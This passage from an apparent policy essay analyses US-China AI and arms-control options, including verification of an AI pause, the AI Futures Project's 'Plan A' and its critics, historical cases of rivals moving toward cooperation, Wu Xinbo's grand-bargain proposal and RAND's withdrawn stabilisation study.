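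Deterrence in the model is also a low standard, because it only requires that cheating not be worthwhile on average. Even at the start of the pause, with as much monitoring as both countries would pay for, a country that cheated anyway would have about a 51 per cent chance of success. Gan leaves out the danger that inspectors will learn military secrets, which may be the drawback that governments care about most.

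### Plan A

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, presents a far more ambitious agreement called Plan A. Millions of people, including Vice President JD Vance, read the group's earlier scenario, *AI 2027*, according to Rodriguez and Cox (2026) in *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. *AI 2040* describes what the group thinks governments should do, not what it expects to happen. In the scenario, a US-China deal delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

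Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a contributor to the project, explains the main steps:

1. The two governments take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, with inspectors in the factories.
2. They trace existing chips through power use and sales records. The project estimates that they could find 98.5 per cent.
3. They move these chips to licensed data centres, which the other side can audit.
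4. They raise the permitted level of AI together. In the mid-2030s they pause at about the level of the best human experts, and use those systems to work out how to make stronger ones safe.

The project assumes that each side will hide the missing 1.5 per cent and use it to cheat. It calculates that a secret programme of that size would take more than a decade to produce a decisive advantage, which is one reason the plan has an end date.

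If one side breaks the deal, the other is supposed to destroy the violator's data centres. The US would build nearly all of its data centres in Mongolia, within China's reach, and China would build its own in Canada. Each side's chips would also stop working unless they regularly received coded messages from the other side. The arrangement is a more organised version of the threat to disable a rival's AI that Hendrycks and his co-authors proposed.

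Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* criticises the plan for letting compute grow while holding back software, the same weakness Gan found in a simple pause. Compute would grow about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. The project thinks each tenfold increase would make runaway AI progress about five times as fast. If the deal collapsed in 2033, progress that would once have taken a year might take two weeks. If it collapsed in 2040, the same progress might take less than a day, and inspectors who needed several days to confirm a violation would be too late.

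Forethought also doubts that the victim would retaliate. If the victim bombed the cheat's data centres, it would lose its own, and the cheat might already have copied its best model elsewhere. Forethought suggests freezing the number of chips first and letting software improve slowly. If that went well, governments could add chips later, whereas destroying chips they had already built would be much harder.

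*AI 2040 is it actually a deal* objects that the plan has no procedure for settling disputes about which training is too dangerous. Radar can detect a missile launch, but experts might disagree for weeks about whether an AI project had broken the rules. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, replied that openness and mutual vulnerability would still be significantly better than the present, and that he would welcome a better structure.

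The political objection is harder to answer. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, points out that the features that might attract China, such as access to American algorithms and time to catch up, are the ones most likely to make Washington refuse. By Forethought's figures, the American share of the world's AI compute would fall from 80 per cent to 35 per cent by 2040 under the deal, while China's would rise from 8 to 20 per cent. Being able to verify such a deal would not make it acceptable to an American president. Friedman reports that the project estimates the plan's chance of happening at 3 to 15 per cent, and its analysis puts the chance that the deal would collapse or weaken seriously within ten years at about 48 per cent. The analysis also found that work on several essential inspection tools had not begun or was behind schedule.

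The chip counts and audits are worth developing even without the rest of the plan, because almost any limit on AI would require them. The data centres in Mongolia and Canada are the least convincing part, because they would give each government the power to cripple the other's economy in a dispute unrelated to AI, and a reason to strike first if it feared an attack.

### How much warning a spending cut needs

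A country can spend less on arms without perfect verification, as long as verification leaves it enough time to rebuild what it cut if the other side violates the agreement. Delays in noticing the violation and deciding what to do reduce that time.

| Months | Rival builds an invasion fleet | Rival secretly improves its AI |
|---|---|---|
| Until the rival has a decisive advantage | 48 | 12 |
| To notice | 6 | 6 |
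| To decide on a response | 6 | 2 |
| Left for rebuilding | 36 | 4 |

A country could restock its ammunition and train new crews in 36 months, but not rebuild its shipyards. In four months it could do little more than resume patrols.

How far the two countries could safely cut therefore depends on what AI can do for an army or navy. If a secret advance in AI could decide a war over Taiwan within a year, neither side could safely give up much that would take more than a few months to rebuild, even if it could count the other's ships accurately. If Ding is right that armed forces take decades to absorb a new technology, the size of China's invasion fleet is a better guide to how far they could cut than its progress in AI. Satellites already provide much of the evidence about the fleet, since China can't build hundreds of landing ships in secret.

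Neither government can be sure which of these is true, so a cautious one would want both kinds of warning before making a lasting 10 per cent cut. It would need regular counts of ships, aircraft and missile launchers, as well as counts of AI chips and records of their use good enough to expose a secret project several months before it produced results. The US and China can begin counting weapons with satellites they already have. Monitoring chips would require inspectors in each other's data centres, which neither government has publicly offered to allow.

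## How rivals have moved towards cooperation

American inspectors first entered Soviet missile bases in 1988, after four decades of rivalry. By then leaders on both sides had begun to change their minds about each other. Several scholars who have studied how such a change begins disagree about how much the first side to move must risk.

### Who moves first, and how far

*How Enemies Become Friends* (2010), by the American political scientist Charles Kupchan, describes four stages by which rival states make peace. First, one state concedes something its rival cares about, without a firm promise of anything in return. The rival responds, and both begin to show restraint. Their societies then build ties through business, study and travel. Finally, politicians and newspapers on each side stop describing the other as an enemy. Kupchan thinks diplomacy usually starts the process and trade follows.

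Kupchan also sets demanding conditions. Each state needs political institutions that restrain its leaders, the two societies need compatible economic and social interests, and it helps if they share a culture. *Stabilizing the U.S.-China Rivalry* (Mazarr, Kerrigan and Lenain, 2025) says the United States and China don't meet these conditions today. It adds that, by Kupchan's account, countries often slide back from friendship into hostility.

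The psychologist Charles Osgood proposed a way for rivals to start cooperating without trusting each other. In *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962), he advised a government to announce a small concession, carry it out on the promised date whatever the rival did, and invite a response without demanding one. The government should repeat this several times while keeping enough weapons to defend itself. President Kennedy did something similar in June 1963, when he said the US would stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as others did. The US and the Soviet Union agreed on a hotline ten days later and soon signed a treaty banning such tests (Graefrath 2026, *Accommodation*). But both went on testing underground, and the arms race continued.

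Andrew Kydd, a political scientist who uses game theory, explains why many gestures achieve so little. In *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005) he argues that a gesture builds trust only if an untrustworthy state would probably not have made it. Suppose Chinese officials think there is a 30 per cent chance that the US is content to live alongside China, and that a contented US would certainly make a particular gesture. After seeing it, they should revise their estimate as follows:

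| Chance that a hostile US would do the same | New estimate that the US is content |
|---|---|
| 100% | 30% |
| 50% | 46% |
| 10% | 81% |

Small gestures tend to fail this test. Take the payoffs used earlier, where racing alone is worth 5, joint restraint 3 and joint racing 1. Suppose two countries make a first deal covering a tenth of the stakes, and each will honour the rest only if the other honoured the first deal. A state that plans to cheat gets 1.4 by cheating at once and 4.8 by honouring the first deal and cheating on the rest, so it will make the gesture. Cheating at once is better only if the first deal covers more than two-thirds of the stakes, far more than a cautious government would risk.

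Breaking a large bargain into small ones, as Jervis advises, limits what a government can lose but reveals little about the other side's intentions. A gesture reveals more if it would set back a dishonest state much more than an honest one.

The other side also has to understand a gesture meant to reassure it. In *How China and America Can Move from Competition to Stability*, Swaine (2026) describes a crisis exercise he helped to organise in the 2010s. The American team moved an aircraft carrier away from a dispute between China and the Philippines to reassure the Chinese team. The Chinese players thought the carrier was now better placed to attack and harder to hit.

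### Britain and the United States, 1895 to 1906

In 1895 President Grover Cleveland demanded that Britain submit its border dispute with Venezuela to arbitration, and hinted at war if it refused. Britain agreed. It had the world's strongest navy, but it also had rivals in Europe, Africa and Asia. In 1901 it gave up its treaty right to an equal say in any canal through Central America. Two years later a British judge sided with the Americans against Canada over Alaska's border. Britain then withdrew most of its warships from the Caribbean and its garrisons from Canada.

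The US responded with restraint of its own. It accepted an arbitration award that gave Britain most of the disputed land, and stayed friendly during Britain's unpopular war in South Africa. Writers and politicians in both countries began to call war between the two nations unthinkable, often by appealing to a shared "Anglo-Saxon" race. In 1917 the two countries fought on the same side, though in the 1930s American officers still kept a plan for war with Britain.

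Neither country saved money. British naval spending nearly doubled between 1895 and 1904, and American naval spending roughly quadrupled over the decade. Britain used the ships it brought home to face Germany.

Graefrath cites Europe's acceptance of American dominance in the region as a model for today. He argues that a government should give way on an issue that is vital to its rival but minor to itself, if the rival's aims are limited. He applies this to Taiwan. He rejects comparisons with Munich, where Britain and France let Hitler take part of Czechoslovakia in 1938, on the grounds that few states have ambitions like Hitler's. Few states do, but a government has to judge its rival's aims before it knows how things will turn out. Three years after the Venezuelan crisis, the US went to war with Spain and took the Philippines. An anxious British minister could reasonably have concluded that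 American aims weren't limited.

### The United States and China, 1971 to 1989

Soviet and Chinese troops fought on their border in 1969, and China's leaders came to fear a Soviet attack more than an American one. President Nixon wanted help leaving Vietnam and a counterweight to the Soviet Union. He began with the kind of small steps Osgood recommended, loosening limits on travel and trade and ending the US Navy's standing patrol of the Taiwan Strait. His adviser Henry Kissinger flew to Beijing in secret in 1971, and Nixon followed in February 1972.

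The larger American concessions came later. In 1979 the US recognised the government in Beijing, broke off official relations with Taiwan, and withdrew its last troops from the island. China in turn accepted that unification would have to wait, and let the US monitor Soviet missile tests from Chinese soil. The two societies also came into contact, and by 1989 about 30,000 Chinese students were in the US.

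American military spending fell in the 1970s, mainly because the Vietnam War ended. The opening to China also helped, because the Pentagon stopped preparing to fight major wars in Europe and Asia at the same time. China made its deepest cuts in the 1980s, under Deng.

The killings around Tiananmen Square in 1989 ended military cooperation, and the Soviet collapse two years later removed the main reason for it. Wu (2025), in *The Case for a Grand Bargain Between America and China*, says the 1970s accord disintegrated along with the Soviet Union. In the 1990s the two governments built a new understanding around trade, which he says broke down during Trump's first term. But the core of the 1970s accord has survived, since the US still recognises Beijing and the two countries haven't fought over Taiwan.

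### Détente in the 1970s

The US and the Soviet Union signed their first limits on nuclear missiles in 1972. They went on to expand trade, accept Europe's post-war borders and, in 1975, link an American and a Soviet spacecraft in orbit. The same year, Cuban troops with Soviet weapons joined the civil war in Angola. The US Congress had already tied trade benefits to Jewish emigration from the Soviet Union, and the Soviet government rejected the trade deal. In 1979 Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan, and President Carter asked the Senate to stop considering a second missile treaty.

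Most of what the United States and the Soviet Union conceded failed Kydd's test, because a state that intended to keep competing could have made the same concessions. The limits they signed in 1972 covered missile launchers but not the warheads on them, so both countries more than doubled their long-range warheads during the decade. Soviet military spending continued to rise, while American spending fell after Vietnam and then rose again.

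The US and the Soviet Union also signed a list of "Basic Principles" in 1972, in which they agreed not to seek advantage at each other's expense. American officials took this as a Soviet promise to stay out of conflicts in poorer countries. Soviet officials took it as recognition that they were America's equals. The US and China now risk interpreting "constructive strategic stability" differently in the same way.

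Mazarr and colleagues defend détente, arguing that the leaders who pursued it meant only to make the contest safer, and that contact with the West weakened Soviet citizens' faith in their own system. They also point out that Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, stopped pursuing nuclear superiority and accepted a Western presence in Berlin that his predecessor had nearly gone to war over. This is a fair defence of détente as a safety measure, but it offers little hope of lower military spending, because détente left most of the reasons for arming in place.

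### The end of the Cold War, 1985 to 1991

Mikhail Gorbachev's first gesture to the US failed. In August 1985 he stopped Soviet nuclear tests and invited the US to do the same. American officials refused, saying the Soviet Union had just finished a series of tests and could pause without much loss.

Gorbachev's later concessions were harder to dismiss. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, the Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the US 846. In December 1988 he told the United Nations that he would cut Soviet forces by 500,000 troops and withdraw six tank divisions from Eastern Europe, along with the units trained to cross rivers in an attack. A government planning to invade Western Europe would have wanted to keep those units above all. In 1989 he let communist governments fall across Eastern Europe without sending in troops.

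The US moved more slowly, but in September 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced that the country would withdraw nearly all its short-range nuclear weapons from abroad and from its ships. Gorbachev answered within eight days. The two countries removed thousands of weapons from service without a treaty, which is the best example of Osgood's method.

Historians disagree about how much credit Ronald Reagan's military build-up deserves for ending the Cold War. Mazarr and colleagues mostly side with those who credit Gorbachev, and note that Reagan sent Soviet leaders reassuring letters after learning that they feared an American attack in 1983. The United States and the Soviet Union both cut their military spending. But Russia and the West never agreed on Russia's place in Europe, and they were enemies again by 2022.

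### Why détente was different

| | Main concession | Military spending | Shared enemy | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain and the US | British withdrawal from the Caribbean | Rose in both | Germany | Lasting friendship |
| US and China | American recognition and withdrawal from Taiwan | Fell in both, partly for other reasons | Soviet Union | Near-partnership until 1989, no war since |
| Détente | Limits on each side's missile launchers | Fell in the US, rose in the Soviet Union | None | Renewed arms race |
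| End of the Cold War | Soviet withdrawal from Eastern Europe | Fell in both | None | Partnership, then hostility with Russia |

In the three more successful cases, one side gave up something the rivalry was about. During détente neither side did, and both kept competing for allies in Africa and Asia. A shared enemy helped Britain and China settle with the US, but Gorbachev settled without one because he had changed his mind about what his country needed.

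Four cases are too few to prove a rule, and a concession that worked is easy to call wise in hindsight. The British case is also the only one that clearly went through all of Kupchan's stages, and Britain had to accept second place to the US in the Western Hemisphere. China and the US each expect the other to make that kind of concession.

AI differs from these cases in ways that make a first move harder:

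- Other governments could count the ships Britain withdrew and the tanks Gorbachev removed. They can't see whether a laboratory has stopped training a model.
- Britain could have sent its ships back to the Caribbean. The US couldn't recall the chips it had sold to China, or a model that a Chinese company had copied.
- Navies belong to governments, but private companies own most of the leading AI models, and their investors may not want to slow down.
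- Britain had about ten years to see how the US used its new position. A government that gives ground in AI may have only months.

Fear of AI accidents might motivate cooperation in place of a shared enemy. The closest precedent is the Concert of Europe, in which monarchs who had lived through the French Revolution and Napoleon's wars worked together for several decades to prevent another upheaval. Mazarr and colleagues estimate that those wars killed more than four million people. They also say that American and Soviet leaders learned restraint from close calls such as the Cuban missile crisis, and doubt that the US and China are near that point. Shared fear has usually come after a disaster or a narrow escape, and a serious AI accident might leave less chance to try again.

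### A grand bargain

Wu Xinbo, who directs the Center for American Studies at Fudan University, published the best-known Chinese proposal for a comprehensive settlement in *Foreign Affairs* on 31 December 2025. He thinks Trump is well placed to agree to one because Trump admires Xi and doesn't see the rivalry as a contest between democracy and dictatorship.

| | The US would | China would |
|---|---|---|
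| Trade and technology | Loosen export controls, take civilian firms off its blacklist, admit more Chinese investment | Buy more American goods, ease limits on rare earths, open its service industries |
| Taiwan | Press Taiwan not to seek formal independence | Keep peaceful unification as its policy and reduce military activity |
| South China Sea | Fly and sail less near China's coast | Say exactly what it claims and stop using force to expand control |
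| World institutions | Accept a larger Chinese role | Spend more on mediation and aid |

Wu also wants the two countries to jointly guarantee peace in Korea. He would begin with trade, then use the trust gained there to address security and world institutions.

A broad deal lets each side trade something it values less for something it values more, which separate talks on chips or Taiwan can't do. But Wu's terms are uneven. The US couldn't take back the technology it released, whereas China could resume its patrols in a day and its mineral controls in a week. The biggest concession he asks of China is to define its claims in the South China Sea, because the government would have to give up some of them in public. The order of his steps is also open to doubt. Kupchan found that trade usually follows a political settlement, and the 2025 trade truce has so far led only to a short extension.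 Wu mentions AI briefly, in a list of subjects for talks.

An American version, Charles Glaser's *U.S.-China Grand Bargain* (2015), asked more of China. It suggested that the US end its commitment to defend Taiwan if China settled its maritime disputes peacefully and officially accepted a long-term American military role in East Asia. That acceptance would be a credible signal of limited aims, since a China that wanted to push the US out of the region would be very reluctant to give it, but Taiwan would still bear most of the risk.

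Both governments may lack interest for now. Brookings' *Why Beijing isn't taking the bait with Trump* (2026) argues that China is strengthening its position for a long contest, not looking for breakthroughs. In Australia, Pearls and Irritations' *Can Washington still strike a grand bargain with Beijing?* responds to Wu by asking what kind of America China would be dealing with after events in Venezuela and the Middle East.

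### Small practical steps

Xiao, in *Beyond the AI Race*, considers sweeping deals unrealistic and suggests four smaller steps. The two countries could compare methods for testing AI safety, rehearse accidents together or in parallel, agree on terms, and set up a way to warn each other of incidents. Xiao adds that AI systems act so fast that a government would have little time to tell a malfunction from an attack. Sun, in *Great Power Rivalry, Shared Responsibilities*, proposes asking the other nuclear states to join the two countries' promise to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons.

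Two American authors, MacCarthy and Schonander, reached similar conclusions in a July article for Brookings. *How the U.S. and China Can Cooperate to Reduce Urgent AI Risks*, the Mexican university UDLAP's summary of their article, says they want engineers and scientists in the official talks and would keep those talks separate from wider political disputes.

Keeping AI talks separate from other disputes may be difficult with China. Mazarr and colleagues observe that Soviet leaders negotiated over missiles while fighting proxy wars in Africa, but that China tends to link issues. China cancelled climate talks after the speaker of the US House of Representatives visited Taiwan, and has asked for relief from export controls as a condition of deeper talks on AI safety.

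By Kydd's reasoning, these steps also reveal little about intentions, because a state that planned to win the race would be happy to compare testing methods and learn from them. They are still worth taking, since a warning line can prevent a war between governments that don't trust each other. But they are unlikely to lead to a settlement by themselves. American and Soviet crews shook hands in space during détente, but their governments still backed opposing sides in Angola's civil war.

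The two routes could be combined. Swaine wants a sequence that links specific political assurances to restraint the other side can check, and eventually to lasting agreements. He says neither government has publicly set one out.

### The report that RAND withdrew

RAND, an American research organisation that does much of its work for the Pentagon, published the study by Mazarr, Kerrigan and Lenain in October 2025. For the project, which a private donor funded, pairs of American and Chinese scholars wrote papers on Taiwan, the South China Sea and technology.

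Mazarr and colleagues write that China has goals that harm the US, and they expect no grand bargain soon. They argue for a stable rivalry, which needs a state of affairs that both sides can accept for now and ways to return to it after a crisis. To get there, each side would have to accept that it can't destroy the other, recognise the other's government as legitimate, and refrain from building weapons that threaten the other's survival.

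They had to deal with the objection that China wants world dominance and would exploit any restraint. Several leading American specialists had drawn that conclusion from Chinese speeches and documents. Mazarr and colleagues went back to the originals and argue that some of these specialists relied on narrow selections, disputed translations and quotations out of context. This weakens the case that coexistence is impossible, but it doesn't show what Xi intends. The report's six general recommendations have fared unevenly since:

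| Recommendation to the US | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Reject total victory and accept the Communist Party's legitimacy | The Pentagon's 2026 strategy says the US doesn't seek to "strangle" or "humiliate" China |
| Rebuild trusted contacts between senior officials | Regular talks led by Bessent and He Lifeng |
| Improve crisis management | Work under way on military communications and the incident channel |
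| Limit cyber operations | No new agreement announced |
| Accept each other's nuclear deterrent | A promise of talks on nuclear risk |
| Start modest joint projects | Science agreement in force, but a proposed US rule would bar most grants for joint work |

On Taiwan, the study suggests that the US say it doesn't support independence, seek permanent separation or oppose peaceful unification. China would say that it prefers peaceful unification and would use force only in extreme circumstances. The study also suggests that the US keep the prospect of war "as hazardous and uncertain as possible for China".

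On technology, it suggests limits on using AI for cyberattacks in peacetime, and later a joint study of how people might lose control of AI. Each country would warn that it would respond at once to interference with its laboratories, data centres or chip factories. Hendrycks and his co-authors proposed nearly the opposite: that rivals threaten such interference.

RAND promoted *Stabilizing the U.S.-China Rivalry* (2025) in its newsletter on 16 October 2025 and highlighted the study's advice to accept the Communist Party's legitimacy. RAND later took the study down, and says on the study's page only that it "has been withdrawn for further review". In a general notice, *Publication Withdrawn*, RAND says it withdraws publications "in exceedingly rare cases", to uphold standards of quality and objectivity or for other reasons. It has not said which applied here.

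The Wire's *The Many Blunders of Trump's China Policy* blames an outcry over the study's passages on Taiwan. That is plausible, but the columnist offers no evidence from RAND and omits the study's advice to keep deterring China. The Japan Times also corrected readers who saw the study as a sign that Washington was about to remake its relationship with China, since the study's authors hoped only for a way to live with the rivalry.

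Hawks mainly criticise the study for underestimating China's growing military and economic power and relying too much on diplomacy, according to Improve the News' *RAND Report Proposes New Framework to Stabilize US-China Ties* (2025). The study's emphasis on deterrence partly answers this. A better criticism is that many of its first steps are statements, which a hostile government could make as easily as a friendly one. Mazarr and colleagues concede that accepting the party's legitimacy wouldn't change China's suspicions in the short term.

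### Where the steps of 2026 belong

The US and China have barely begun the first stage of Kupchan's sequence. Trump has delayed weapons for Taiwan and allowed sales of the H200 chip, and China has flown fewer aircraft near the island. Each government can quickly reverse its own apparent concessions, and Trump called the weapons a negotiating chip. The tariff and mineral suspensions are mutual, as in the second stage, but they depend on threats and expire on 10 January.

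Ties between the two societies have weakened, with fewer Chinese students in the US and fewer joint papers. But each side now describes the other a little less harshly, as seen in American polls and Trump's praise for Xi. Critics think the new language favours China. ChinaFile's *We Can Live with China (But Drop ‘Constructive Strategic Stability’)* (2026) argues that Xi had won control of the agenda before Trump landed in Beijing in May.

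### The next costly signal

The US could address Chinese suspicion of its controls by dropping those that do little for its security. According to The Wire, its blacklist named about 1,100 Chinese companies in 2025, and the suspended rule on subsidiaries would have raised the number to 20,000. The US could announce a date for removing companies that matter to neither weapons nor frontier models, and permanently exempt their subsidiaries. It would give up little by doing so if it cares mainly about security, but a good deal if it wants to weaken China's economy. Huawei, Wu's example of a civilian firm, would be a poor choice because it designs China's leading AI chips.

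China says it prefers to unify with Taiwan peacefully, but its neighbours doubt this. China could reassure them by following Gorbachev's example and giving up equipment useful mainly for an invasion. In 2025 analysts spotted new Chinese barges that stand on legs and can form a pier on an open beach. China could scrap them and move some of its amphibious brigades away from the coast facing Taiwan, and satellites could confirm both. Moving the brigades and disbanding some of them would be more convincing than scrapping the barges, which China's shipyards could replace fairly quickly.

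There is no equally good signal in AI yet. Either government could let the other's inspectors count the chips in one of its largest data centres, but a country with a secret project elsewhere could allow the same inspection. The visit would still be a useful trial of the inspections that any later limit would need.

Neither the American nor the Chinese step requires a treaty. Trump and Xi could each announce his country's step in Miami on 14 December and give a date by which the other side could check that it had been taken.
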